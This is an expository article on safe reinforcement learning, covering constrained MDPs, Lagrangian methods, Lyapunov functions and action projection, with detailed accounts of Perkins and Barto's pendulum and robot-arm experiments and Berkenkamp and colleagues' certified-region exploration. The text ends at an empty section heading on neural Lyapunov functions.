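# Lyapunov and Projection Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning, from Perkins and Barto to Modern Constrained Methods

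## Constraints, exploration and Lyapunov functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the agent from doing damage, either once it has finished learning or, which is harder, while it is still learning. Two connected groups of methods address the harder problem. Lyapunov methods determine which behaviour to permit, using a technique from control engineering for proving that a system settles down. Projection methods use optimisation to replace a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one.

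### States, actions and exploration

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the system is in a state xₜ (for a robot arm, the angles and speeds of its joints). The agent chooses an action aₜ and incurs an immediate cost c(xₜ, aₜ), and the system moves to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | xₜ, aₜ). A policy π specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Many papers have the agent maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost; the two differ only in sign.

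The value function of a policy gives the total cost to expect from each starting state:

Vπ(x) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ) | x₀ = x, π ]

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less. The value of a state equals the expected cost of the next action plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Most learning algorithms use this relation to estimate values from experience. They need experience because the agent usually does not know P. To find out whether an untried action is better than the one it currently prefers, the agent has to take it, which is called exploration.

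A robot learning to cross a room with an open stairwell may end up with a policy that steers well clear of the stairs. But if it knew nothing about stairs at the start, it probably learned to avoid them by falling, which is harmless only in a simulator. Perkins and Barto (2002) noted in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that early performance is often poor, that exploratory actions can spoil the behaviour of an agent that already performs well, and that for many algorithms performance does not improve steadily during learning. Stopping the learning removes the exploratory actions, but one may still not know whether the learned policy is safe in every situation. Depending on the safety criterion, that question can even be undecidable.

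### The constrained Markov decision process

One could try to teach the robot about stairs by adding a large penalty to its cost. The designer then has to price a fall in units of travel time, and if the price is too low the agent will sometimes find it worth paying. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. In the notation of Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, it adds two items to the ordinary model: a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0, which the agent incurs in state x, and a cost limit d₀. For a policy π that starts in x₀, define

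Cπ(x₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ) ]  (expected task cost)

Dπ(x₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(xₜ) ]  (expected total constraint cost)

The problem is to minimise Cπ(x₀) over all policies that satisfy Dπ(x₀) ≤ d₀. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible.

Optimal policies for CMDPs are in general random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Suppose the agent chooses once between a fast route, with task cost 1 and constraint cost 10, and a slow route, with task cost 3 and constraint cost 0, and the expected constraint cost must not exceed 5. Always taking the fast route breaks this limit, while always taking the slow route respects it at a task cost of 3. The best feasible policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, which gives an expected constraint cost of 5 and an expected task cost of 2.

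When there are finitely many states and actions and P is known, linear programming solves the problem, because both expected totals are linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The problem is hard when the agent must learn P by acting, or when there are too many states to list.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach to those cases turns the constraint back into a penalty but adjusts the price automatically. The Lagrangian method introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for a solution of

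min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of Cπ(x₀) + λ (Dπ(x₀) − d₀)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on the combined cost c + λd, using any standard learning method, and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the constraint cost exceeds the limit and lowers it if the cost is below the limit. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) analysed this approach for countable state spaces. The approach is popular largely because it is easy to implement.

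The two routes show how the agent can fail to settle on the coin toss. At multiplier λ, the fast route has a total cost of 1 + 10λ and the slow one a total cost of 3, so the agent prefers the fast route as long as λ is below 0.2. If λ starts at 0 and the agent re-optimises fully after each adjustment, it takes the fast route every time, at twice the permitted constraint cost, until λ has climbed past 0.2. Then it switches to the slow route, the constraint cost drops to 0, λ falls, and the agent switches back. This cycle repeats, but over many rounds the agent takes each route about half the time, and its average constraint cost meets the limit.

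Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, but both features of the toy case remain. The first is early violation. Chow and colleagues note that each training step pushes towards a safe solution, but the current value of λ may still produce an unsafe policy. The procedure ensures safety only once it converges. The second is the gap between the average and the individual policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the standard guarantees for such methods hold only for a mixture, which means storing every policy from training and drawing one at random to run. Any single draw may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, although the guarantee does not apply to it. In a small grid-world test, the last policy of a standard Lagrangian method kept oscillating.

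They add a quadratic penalty on the violation and prove that the final policy comes within ε of both the optimum and the limit. The number of adjustments to λ grows like 1/ε², and when the policy is a table with one entry per state and action, the number of gradient evaluations grows like 1/ε⁶. The penalty fixes the second defect but not the first, because the bound on the violation after T adjustments shrinks only like 1/√T and so allows large violations early in training.

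### Three guarantees that go by the name "safe"

A limit on an expected total is only one meaning of safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways to write the constraint, and control engineers often mean something else by safety. For the methods in these two families, three guarantees matter most.

Stability means that a system reaches a chosen state or region, stays near it, or converges to it. Perkins and Barto define several versions, from reaching a set of states at least once to entering it and never leaving. A stable pendulum ends up where the designer wanted it, but it may hit someone on the way unless the guarantee also covers its path.

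A per-step constraint applies along the system's whole path. It requires the system never to enter a forbidden state, or to keep the constraint cost below a threshold at every step. A robot can meet such a constraint without accomplishing anything, for example by circling forever in the middle of an empty room.

The remaining guarantee, which the CMDP provides, bounds only the expected total cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit. Suppose a robot incurs a constraint cost of 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden zone, with no discounting and a limit of 5. It stays out of the zone in nine runs out of ten and spends 40 steps there in the tenth. The average cost is 4, so the policy is feasible even though one run in ten reaches eight times the limit. The policy violates the every-step constraint. It also violates the intermediate requirement that the total stay below 5 in every run,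 which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes is stricter than a bound on the expectation. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes another way to account for bad runs, which is to replace the expected cost with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. In this example, the average over the worst tenth of runs is 40, so the policy would fail the same limit of 5.

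Expected totals are still useful. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends them for quantities such as energy consumption, where low use on one day offsets high use on another, and calls for limits at every step where the aim is to avoid accidents. A strict enough limit on the expected total can also keep most runs free of violations. If the constraint cost counts visits to forbidden states, the expected count is at least as large as the probability of one or more visits, so a limit of 0.01 keeps at least 99% of runs out of those states entirely. With a limit of 0, violations have probability zero. However, a very low limit may leave no feasible policy, or only very cautious ones.

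When the guarantee starts to hold also matters. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm they survey guarantees safety during training or only after convergence. Only one of the algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on an expected total has a guarantee during training, compared with seven of the eight with a fixed threshold at every step.

That contrast makes the second group look slightly better than it is, since its guarantees depend on what the designer knows about the system. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "hard guarantee" for methods whose model covers every disturbance that can occur. A 2018 method by Gal Dalal and colleagues corrects actions in the last layer of a policy network. The other survey lists it as safe both during and after training, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes it as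 only probabilistic.

### Lyapunov functions

In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to guarantee that a system is stable without predicting its future states. Perkins and Barto illustrate it with a ball rolling on a horizontal plane. Because the ball loses energy to friction, we don't have to compute its path to know that it will stop.

Let the ball have mass 1 and velocity v, and let friction slow it in proportion to its velocity, so that dv/dt = −bv with b > 0. Its kinetic energy is V(v) = ½v². The energy changes at the rate

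dV/dt = v · dv/dt = −bv²

which is negative whenever the ball is moving. Energy cannot fall below zero, so the ball slows towards rest. The argument gives no information about where the ball stops, because position does not appear in V.

A Lyapunov function generalises the energy. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give the standard conditions for a target state x*: V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 in every other state, and dV/dt ≤ 0 along the system's trajectories (the descent condition). If the descent condition holds, a system that starts in a set {x : V(x) ≤ k} stays in it, so each such set is invariant. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to the target. The starting states from which it converges form the region of attraction. Learning algorithms mostly work in discrete time steps, where the descent condition compares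 V before and after each step.

Friction slows the ball automatically, but an agent chooses its actions. Suppose the ball has no friction but has a motor that applies a force u, so that dv/dt = u. Its energy then changes at the rate vu, which is negative whenever the agent makes the motor push against the motion. The function V is now a control Lyapunov function, meaning that in every state except the target, at least one available action makes V decrease. *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization* (Sontag, 1989) states the condition for systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. For a single input, let a(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) and b(x) = ∇V(x)·g(x). Then V changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)u, and in every state except the target, some u must make this rate negative.

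The mathematician Zvi Artstein had proved that a smooth function of this kind implies the existence of a stabilising controller. Sontag wrote one down:

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b  (and u = 0 where b = 0)

For the motorised ball, a = 0 and b = v, and the formula reduces to u = −v. The controller imitates friction.

For reinforcement learning, the set of actions that satisfy the descent condition matters more than the single controller. If an agent chooses only from that set, the stability argument holds however it chooses, even at random. Perkins and Barto built their 2002 theorems on this observation. V is often hard to find. For the ball it comes from physics, but for most systems someone has to design it by hand or learn it from data. Chow and colleagues use "Lyapunov function" more broadly, for a function that bounds the future constraint cost, extending the idea from stability to CMDPs.

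### Projection, and how the two families fit together

Suppose the agent proposes an action outside the permitted set. A natural correction is to change it as little as possible. The Euclidean projection of a point z onto a set K is the point of K closest to it:

Π(z) = the y in K that minimises ‖y − z‖²

If K is closed, non-empty and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), exactly one such point exists. Without convexity there may be ties: a robot heading straight for the centre of a round pillar can pass it equally well on either side. The simplest useful case is a single linear constraint, K = {y : g·y ≤ h}, for which the answer takes one line:

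Π(z) = z − max(0, g·z − h) g / ‖g‖²

A point that already satisfies the constraint does not move, and any other point moves straight to the boundary.

The descent condition has this form when the action enters the dynamics linearly. Dawson and colleagues describe the resulting filter, which considers all actions that make V fall at a rate of at least cV, for a chosen c > 0, and takes the one closest to what the existing policy proposed. If the motorised ball rolls at v = 2, so that V = 2, and c = 1, the condition 2u ≤ −2 permits every force of −1 or below. The filter therefore leaves a proposed force of −3 unchanged and replaces +1 with −1.

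A Lyapunov function defines which behaviour is permitted, and projection corrects proposed behaviour that is not. Each can be used without the other. Perkins and Barto do not need projection because every action available to their agents already decreases the Lyapunov function. Projection works with any permitted set the designer can compute, whether it comes from a Lyapunov function, a control barrier function (which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region) or a learned forecast of the constraint cost.

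Action projection corrects each action just before the system executes it, whereas policy-update projection corrects the policy's parameters after each learning step. Chow and colleagues developed a version of each. They derived a constraint for every state from a Lyapunov function, then enforced those constraints by projecting either the action or the parameters.

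## Perkins and Barto: permitting only actions that descend

There are usually many ways to descend on a given Lyapunov function, and some are more efficient than others. Perkins and Barto trace the idea of using this freedom back at least to Kalman and Bertram (1960), whose survey of Lyapunov's method lists optimising control systems among the method's uses. Later engineers used the freedom to make controllers more efficient or more robust, but they designed the controller fully in advance. Perkins and Barto gave the choice to an agent that was still learning, so their guarantee had to hold whatever the agent did.

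### Mixing two safe policies

Barto had already helped build a similar system in 1994. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, he, Singh and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal as fast as possible without touching the walls. They used harmonic functions, which robot planners already used to find safe paths. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of the values around it, so the function has no dips where a robot moving downhill could get stuck. The downhill direction leads the robot either straight away from the walls (the Dirichlet policy, π_D) or along them (the Neumann policy, π_N), depending on the boundary condition the designer chooses.

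The agent's only decision in state x was a number k(x) between 0 and 1, which set the action to

(1 − k(x)) π_D(x) + k(x) π_N(x)

At a wall, one of the two directions is perpendicular to the wall and the other is parallel to it, so no mixture points into the wall. Elsewhere the two directions could cancel and leave the robot stuck, but exact cancellation is very unlikely and the program can check for it. Any choice of k therefore brings the robot safely to the goal, provided that the robot can change its velocity at will. The simulated robot had limited acceleration, so the guarantee did not strictly hold for it.

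In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, the agent needed 100 trials to reach a level of performance that an agent choosing raw accelerations took more than 20,000 trials to reach. The raw-acceleration agent also hit the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better. Singh and colleagues considered giving up that 6% acceptable for the sake of safety in many problems.

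Perkins and Barto describe the two surfaces as Lyapunov functions, which somewhat qualifies the statement in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) that their work was the first to use such functions with reinforcement learning. They also point out that the trick does not generalise, because a mixture of two downhill directions need not go downhill on either surface. Their own method uses a single function and several controllers that all descend on it.

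### From the 2000 report to the 2002 paper

Sascha Engelbrecht started this research as a postdoc at the University of Massachusetts, and it first appeared in a technical report by Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Lyapunov-based controllers of the time reliably brought a system to its target but generally ignored how efficiently it got there. Reinforcement learning improved efficiency but might never reach the target. Researchers had shown that popular algorithms such as Q-learning could diverge when they approximated the value function instead of storing a separate entry for every state. The report therefore based its guarantee on limits to the actions the learner could choose, not on the learning algorithm.

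It proposed three designs. The strictest allows only actions that lower the Lyapunov function by at least a fixed amount at every step. A looser design hands control to a stabilising controller with a fixed probability at each step. Between these interventions, the learner may take any action that doesn't raise the function. The loosest design keeps the interventions but lets the learner take any action between them. Perkins and colleagues compared the designs on a pendulum, with 20 runs of 100,000 trials for each setting. The loosest did far worse than the others early on but had the best final test times, about 6% faster than the stabilising controller alone.

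The report ended by suggesting that the trade-off could be avoided by letting the learner's share of control rise gradually to 1. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, hand over control in a similar way. Their learner acts when the estimated value of its proposed action improves on the best estimate so far in the episode by a set margin. Otherwise it acts with a probability that rises during training until the original controller is no longer used. Under stated assumptions, they derive a lower bound on the probability that the finished policy reaches the goal and stays there, but they do not claim that the policy satisfies any safety constraint.

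Two conference papers followed the report. Perkins and Barto (2001), in *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis*, applied the same reasoning to planning. Search algorithms can run forever in an infinite state space even when a solution exists, and a Lyapunov function can guarantee that a path to the goal exists and that the search will find it. The title of the other paper, *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, also describes the subject of the 2002 journal paper, which gives the fullest account of the method.

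In the journal paper, the agent chooses among a handful of controllers supplied by the designer rather than choosing forces directly. Each action runs one controller for a fixed period, usually a second, before the agent chooses again. Because the designer has built every controller to descend on the same Lyapunov function, Perkins and Barto can promise satisfactory behaviour for "virtually any reinforcement learning algorithm", including during exploration. Huber and Grupen had also removed unsafe actions from a learning robot's repertoire, but their restriction only kept the robot safe, whereas the descent condition also brings the system to its goal.

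### Two theorems

Let T be the target set and let L be a function of the state that is positive everywhere outside T. (Perkins and Barto write L for what the previous section called V.) Fix a number Δ > 0.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose that from every state outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least Δ. Then from any state x outside T, the system enters T within k = ⌈L(x)/Δ⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

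*Proof.* Suppose the system takes k steps from x without entering T. Each step lowers L by at least Δ, so L ends at or below L(x) − kΔ, which is at most 0. But L is positive outside T, so the system must have entered T.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it holds even if the agent's value estimates have diverged. On its way to T, the system also stays in the set of states where L is no higher than at the start, which may itself be a useful safety property. The theorem guarantees this only at the moments when one action ends and the next begins, but the controllers in the examples below also keep L from rising in between.

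If random disturbances act on the system, there may be no controller that can make L fall at every step, so the second theorem requires only some chance that L falls.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose L never exceeds some number U outside T. Suppose also that at every step outside T, whatever has happened before, the agent has probability at least q of choosing a "good" action, meaning one that has probability at least p of either entering T or lowering L by at least Δ. Then the system eventually enters T with probability 1, and the probability that it has not done so within k steps falls exponentially as k grows.

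*Proof.* Let n = ⌈U/Δ⌉. The argument for Theorem 1 shows that n successful descents in a row bring the system into T from any state. The probability of n successes in a row is at least (pq)ⁿ, which is positive. Divide time into blocks of n steps. The probability that m consecutive blocks all contain a failure is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

This proof needs the upper bound U because the theorem does not restrict the unsuccessful steps, which may raise L. With the bound, the system is never more than n successful steps from the target, however much earlier steps have raised L.

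"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose n = 20 and pq = 0.1. Each block of 20 steps has a guaranteed success probability of only 10⁻²⁰, so at one step per second, a wait far longer than the age of the universe would be consistent with the theorem. The 2000 design that forbids the learner to raise L avoids this problem. If the stabilising controller takes over with probability 0.1 per step, it needs 20 turns in total instead of 20 in a row, which takes at most 200 steps on average.

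### Swinging up a pendulum

The main example is a pendulum that hangs from a motorised pivot. The agent has to bring it upright and nearly stationary in as little time as possible. With length, mass and gravity all set to 1, the angle θ from upright obeys

d²θ/dt² = sin θ + u

where u is the motor's torque, at most 0.225 in either direction. That is enough to hold the pendulum about 13 degrees from hanging straight down, so the motor has to swing it back and forth to build up energy.

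The mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²  (ω = dθ/dt)

It is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. If the energy is exactly 2 and the motor switches off, the pendulum coasts up towards the balanced position. The agent therefore only has to raise E to 2, and the natural Lyapunov function is the shortfall, L = 2 − E. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion gives

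dE/dt = −ω sin θ + ω (sin θ + u) = ωu

L therefore falls whenever the motor pushes in the direction of motion.

Always pushing that way at full torque can fail, because at some positions the torque exactly balances gravity. A pendulum that comes to rest there stays there, gaining no more energy. Perkins and Barto's controllers halve the torque near these positions, which keeps the pendulum accelerating one way or the other. Elsewhere, one controller uses full torque and the other uses half. Perkins and Barto prove that running either controller for a fixed control period raises the energy by at least some Δ that does not depend on the starting state. Theorem 1 then applies to any way of switching between the two.

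Perkins and Barto do not give a value for Δ. A pendulum hanging at rest has L = 2, so Theorem 1 guarantees that it reaches the required energy within 2/Δ steps of one second. Starting from rest at the bottom, the half-torque controller adds only about 0.006 to the energy in its first second, so Δ is at most about 0.006 and the theorem cannot guarantee arrival in fewer than about 340 steps. In the experiments, the slowest trial with these two controllers took 35 seconds, so the theorem rules out failure but is a poor guide to typical speed.

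### What the guarantee changed

Perkins and Barto trained four agents that differed in the controllers they could choose from. The controllers included the two energy-raising ones, constant full torque in either direction, and a standard linear controller that can balance the pendulum once it is nearly upright. Three of the agents only had to bring the energy to 2, after which the pendulum coasted. The fourth had to bring the pendulum all the way upright, so its design used the least prior knowledge.

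All four agents used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the future cost of each action in each state and updates the estimates after every step. Each agent had 25 independent runs of 20,000 learning trials, during which it chose a random action one time in ten. A test trial without learning or random actions followed each learning trial. All trials had a limit of 900 steps. The table gives learning results before the slash and test results after it, with times in seconds.

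| Controllers available | First ten trials that reached the goal | Mean time, first ten trials | Mean time, last 1,000 trials | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% / 100% | 25.4 / 25.4 | 21.2 / 21.0 | 34.6 / 35.2 |
| Energy-raising and constant torque | 100% / 96.0% | 35.8 / 70.7 | 21.0 / 19.8 | 80.9 / timed out |
| Constant torque only | 100% / 82.4% | 62.1 / 222 | 21.4 / 19.5 | 171 / timed out |
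| Constant torque and linear controller, no coasting | 88.4% / 50.4% | 317 / 584 | 22.3 / 18.7 | timed out / timed out |

The agent restricted to energy-raising controllers was the only one that never failed a trial. At the start of learning it averaged 25.4 seconds, close to the 24.83 seconds that the full-torque controller takes on its own. The agent with the least prior knowledge averaged 317 seconds in its first ten learning trials.

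Adding constant torques to the energy-raising controllers removes the guarantee for the test trials, because an agent that always prefers the same constant torque can send the pendulum round a closed cycle that never reaches the required energy. The agent's early tests took twice as long as its learning trials because random actions eventually broke such cycles during learning. Exploration satisfies Theorem 2 here, although it is usually a threat to safety. Perkins and Barto set q to 0.1, the rate of random actions. Only half of those actions are certain to be energy-raising ones, so 0.05 would be a safer value, but the conclusion is the same for any positive q.

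In all three designs that end with coasting, the energy never exceeds 2, because the motor stops adding energy at that point. This limit protects the equipment from dangerously fast motion. It has little to do with descent, and it holds even for the agent that has only constant torques and no guarantee of reaching the goal.

### Why the constraint costs speed

By the end of training, the ranking in the test trials had reversed. The agent that had to gain energy at every step needed 21.0 seconds, while the one with the least prior knowledge needed 18.7.

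The reason lies in the formula dE/dt = ωu. Near the end of each swing the pendulum moves slowly, so pushing in the direction of motion adds almost no energy and delays the turn. An unconstrained agent can push against the motion instead. This loses a little energy but turns the pendulum round sooner, so it spends more time moving fast, when the same torque adds energy quickly. The descent condition forbids this loss, so the constrained agent could only switch to half torque near the turn, which recovers part of the advantage.

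The difference between 21.0 and 18.7 seconds overstates how much the descent condition slowed the agent, because the fastest agent also did not have to coast. It could keep accelerating and then brake near the top. A pendulum that reaches the required energy at the bottom of its swing takes a little over six seconds to coast the rest of the way. The two other unconstrained agents coasted just as the constrained one did, and they finished in 19.8 and 19.5 seconds. Compared with those two, the descent condition made the final policy 6 to 8% slower.

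The constrained agent is slower only after exploration stops. In the last 1,000 learning trials, where one action in ten was still random, it averaged 21.2 seconds, while the agent with the least prior knowledge averaged 22.3. Random actions do little harm to the constrained agent because it chooses between two good controllers, whereas a random constant torque can spoil a well-timed swing. The constraint may therefore not slow a system that has to keep learning while in use.

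### When noise already guarantees success

A variant of the pendulum task shows that a probability-one guarantee can be of little use. Random disturbances jolt the pendulum's position, and the agent must keep it within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. No controller can hold it there indefinitely, but the disturbances are certain to push it back eventually whatever the controller does, so every agent has the same guarantee.

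The two agents' results still differed a great deal. One agent chose among three controllers that all steered the pendulum towards upright and differed only in what they did once it was there. The other chose among constant torques. In the first test trial, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds away from upright with the steering controllers and 922 with the constant torques. In the worst test trial with the steering controllers, it spent 635 seconds outside the region around upright, while in some trials with constant torques it never entered that region. After 1,000 trials the averages were 193 and 203 seconds respectively, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Here the built-in knowledge improved early learning without visibly harming later performance.

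### A robot arm

The hardest test was a simulated arm with three joints, which had to stretch out horizontally and stop. The cost function penalized the arm's distance from that position and any torque beyond what was needed to hold it there. Agents that chose among constant torques almost never succeeded in pilot experiments.

Engineers usually control such arms by feedback linearisation. The controller computes torques that cancel gravity and the interactions between the joints, so that the arm behaves like a simple linear system. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for linear systems, then provides a stabilising controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. The drawback is that the motors waste effort cancelling dynamics that the controller could have used.

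Perkins and Barto built five controllers in this way. One was the standard design that defines L, and two others approached the target faster or more gently. The remaining two folded the arm, which makes it easier to swing about the first joint, instead of moving it to the target. Only the standard design was guaranteed to descend on L, so Perkins and Barto added an override to make the other four descend. Each of the four runs only while L is at least 0.1 and falling at a rate of at least 0.1. Otherwise, the standard controller takes over. This resembles the safety filters of later work, except that those filters search for the closest permitted torque, while the override switches to the standard controller.

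The constrained agent had the standard controller and the four with overrides. The free agent had all five without overrides. Each agent had 25 runs of 1,000 suites, where a suite contained a learning trial and a test trial from each of nine starting positions.

| Cost per trial, without noise | Constrained agent | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| First ten suites, learning | 478 | 806 |
| First ten suites, test | 445 | 2,219 |
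| Last 100 suites, learning | 353 | 442 |
| Last 100 suites, test | 320 | 284 |
| Worst single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 |

The standard controller alone has an average cost of 434. The constrained agent started close to that figure and ended 26% below it, so the descent condition left it considerable room to improve. The free agent's average cost in its final tests was 11% lower than the constrained agent's, but its worst test trial had a hundred times the cost of the constrained agent's worst. The free agent's early tests averaged 2,219, with a margin of error of 1,900. The margin is probably that wide because a few disastrous trials dominate the average.

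Both agents had access to the reliable standard controller, but the unconstrained agent did not have to use it. It could fold the arm and keep it folded until the trial timed out. Perkins and Barto conclude that well-designed actions are not enough to ensure good behaviour and that the constraint itself is responsible for it. Adding noise to the joint positions barely changed the results. With noise, the worst test trials had costs of 2,488 with the constraint and 244,580 without it.

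### What the designer has to know

The method needs a Lyapunov function, and Perkins and Barto concede that finding one may not be easy. It also suits only tasks that involve bringing a system to a target, keeping it there, or making it follow a given path. As with any stability guarantee, descending on L does not by itself keep the arm from hitting someone on the way to the target.

The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are exact. Even in simulation, the time steps of 0.01 seconds usually made the pendulum overshoot the energy of 2 by around 0.0001, so Perkins and Barto had to add a small braking torque during the coast. A real pendulum has friction, so it would lose energy on the way up and fall short of the top unless the controller kept compensating.

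Perkins and Barto also saw Theorem 2 as provisional. An upper bound on L is an unusual condition in the literature on random systems, and they proposed looking for versions with other conditions, such as requiring that L not rise on average from one step to the next.

The most awkward concession is that safety during learning stops being a problem if the designer knows the dynamics, because the designer can then train the agent in simulation, where accidents do no harm. The designer knew the dynamics in all the examples, because the Lyapunov analysis depended on them. The guarantee matters most for partly unknown systems, where it is also hardest to obtain. Perkins and Barto conjectured that the same approach would work if one function could serve as a Lyapunov function for every system the agent might face. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning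 with Stability Guarantees*, instead let the agent learn the dynamics from data it collected safely.

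## Learning the dynamics or the Lyapunov function from data

Perkins and Barto's method requires the designer to know the equations of motion and find a Lyapunov function for them. Later methods learn one or both from data. Berkenkamp and colleagues learn the dynamics, but the designer must still supply the Lyapunov function. Neural Lyapunov methods learn the function, but proving that it is valid usually requires the equations of motion. Some algorithms learn from samples alone and need neither the equations nor a supplied Lyapunov function, but their guarantees are much weaker and generally do not cover the learning process.

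### Exploring inside a certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, aₜ) + g(xₜ, aₜ)

Here h is a rough model from physics and g is its unknown error. The agent starts with a baseline policy that stabilises the system in a small region around the target. Each action yields a noisy measurement of the next state, and the agent fits a Gaussian process model of the dynamics to these measurements. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state as μ(x, a), with a standard deviation σ(x, a) that is small near past measurements and large elsewhere.

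The safety argument assumes that σ is reliable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state must lie within βσ(x, a) of the prediction for every state and action, throughout learning, for some known β. Let K_V be a Lipschitz constant of V, meaning that V changes by at most K_V per unit of distance. Then the value of V after the next step is at most

U(x, a) = V(μ(x, a)) + K_V β σ(x, a)

If U(x, π(x)) < V(x), the policy lowers V from state x even when the model is as wrong as the assumption allows.

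No computer can check infinitely many states one by one. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the state space, so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and add a margin to the check:

U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Kτ  at every grid point x with V(x) ≤ c

K is a Lipschitz constant for the one-step change in V, computed from the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Between grid points, this change differs from its value at the nearest grid point by at most Kτ, so V must fall there too. The algorithm looks for the largest c that passes. Since V falls throughout {x : V(x) ≤ c}, this set is a region of attraction.

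For example, suppose V(x) = |x| on a line, the model predicts that the policy halves x at each step, and the grid points are 0.02 apart. Then τ = 0.01, K = 1.5 and the margin is 0.015. At x = 1 the predicted next value is 0.5, so the check succeeds as long as βσ is below 0.485. At x = 0.02 the check fails even if βσ is zero, because V would have to fall below 0.005 and it falls only to 0.01. The check always fails close to the target, where V is smaller than the margin. The theory handles that area by assuming that V decreases wherever the baseline policy is already known to be safe.

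Learning repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent on its estimated cost plus a penalty for failing the check.
2. Find the largest level set on which the new policy passes.
3. Among the states in that set and the actions with U(x, a) ≤ c, choose the pair about which the model is most uncertain.
4. Drive the system to that state with the current policy, take the action, and update the model with the result.

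In step 3, the exploratory action may raise V, unlike the actions allowed under Perkins and Barto's first theorem. It only has to leave the system inside the certified set, from which the current policy can bring it back. The new measurement reduces σ nearby, including at states just outside the set. More grid points then pass the check, and the set can grow. If a policy update shrinks the set, the agent can return to the previous policy.

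### What the theorem assumes, and the pendulum test

The safety result requires a reliable σ, known Lipschitz constants, a valid V and the baseline policy. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set never extends beyond the true region of attraction.

To prove that the set also grows, Berkenkamp and colleagues need to know how smooth the unknown error g is, in the form of a bound B on its norm in a space of functions that the Gaussian process defines. They also assume limited measurement noise, a fully observed state and an agent that can reach any state in the certified set. The confidence factor after n measurements is then

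βₙ = B + 4s √(Γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s is the noise level and Γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has explored at least as much as a hypothetical agent that knows the next value of V to within ε. The supplied V still limits the result, because states outside its largest valid level set remain off limits however much data the agent collects. B is also hard to justify in practice, since it describes a function that the agent has barely observed.

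The test system was a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The rough model was linear, used too small a mass and ignored friction, so the policy computed from it had only a small region of attraction. The learned policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the learned policy controlled it much better than the initial policy had. The certified region had also grown and still lay inside the true region.

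Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's estimated future cost as the Lyapunov function V. Without discounting, V falls at each step by the cost just incurred, so it decreases wherever the cost is positive. With a discount factor γ, V decreases only where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ)V, but the grid check would catch any states where it doesn't decrease.

The theoretical βₙ is so cautious that learning would have been slow, so the experiment fixed β at 2. The resulting bounds of two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases, but they apply to each state separately and no longer to all states together. If the errors at 10,000 grid points were independent, about 500 of them would fall outside the bounds. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the true number may well have been zero, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

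The grid is the main obstacle to larger systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10⁴ checks, while a system with six needs 10¹². At a million checks per second, the pendulum takes a hundredth of a second and the larger system takes eleven and a half days, and the algorithm repeats the checks after every policy update. The margin also grows, because Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in each coordinate, which makes τ three times larger in six dimensions than in two at the same spacing. They point out that updates need not happen in real time, because the agent can safely use any certified policy indefinitely. For larger systems, they suggest making the grid finer only where necessary.

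### Neural Lyapunov functions

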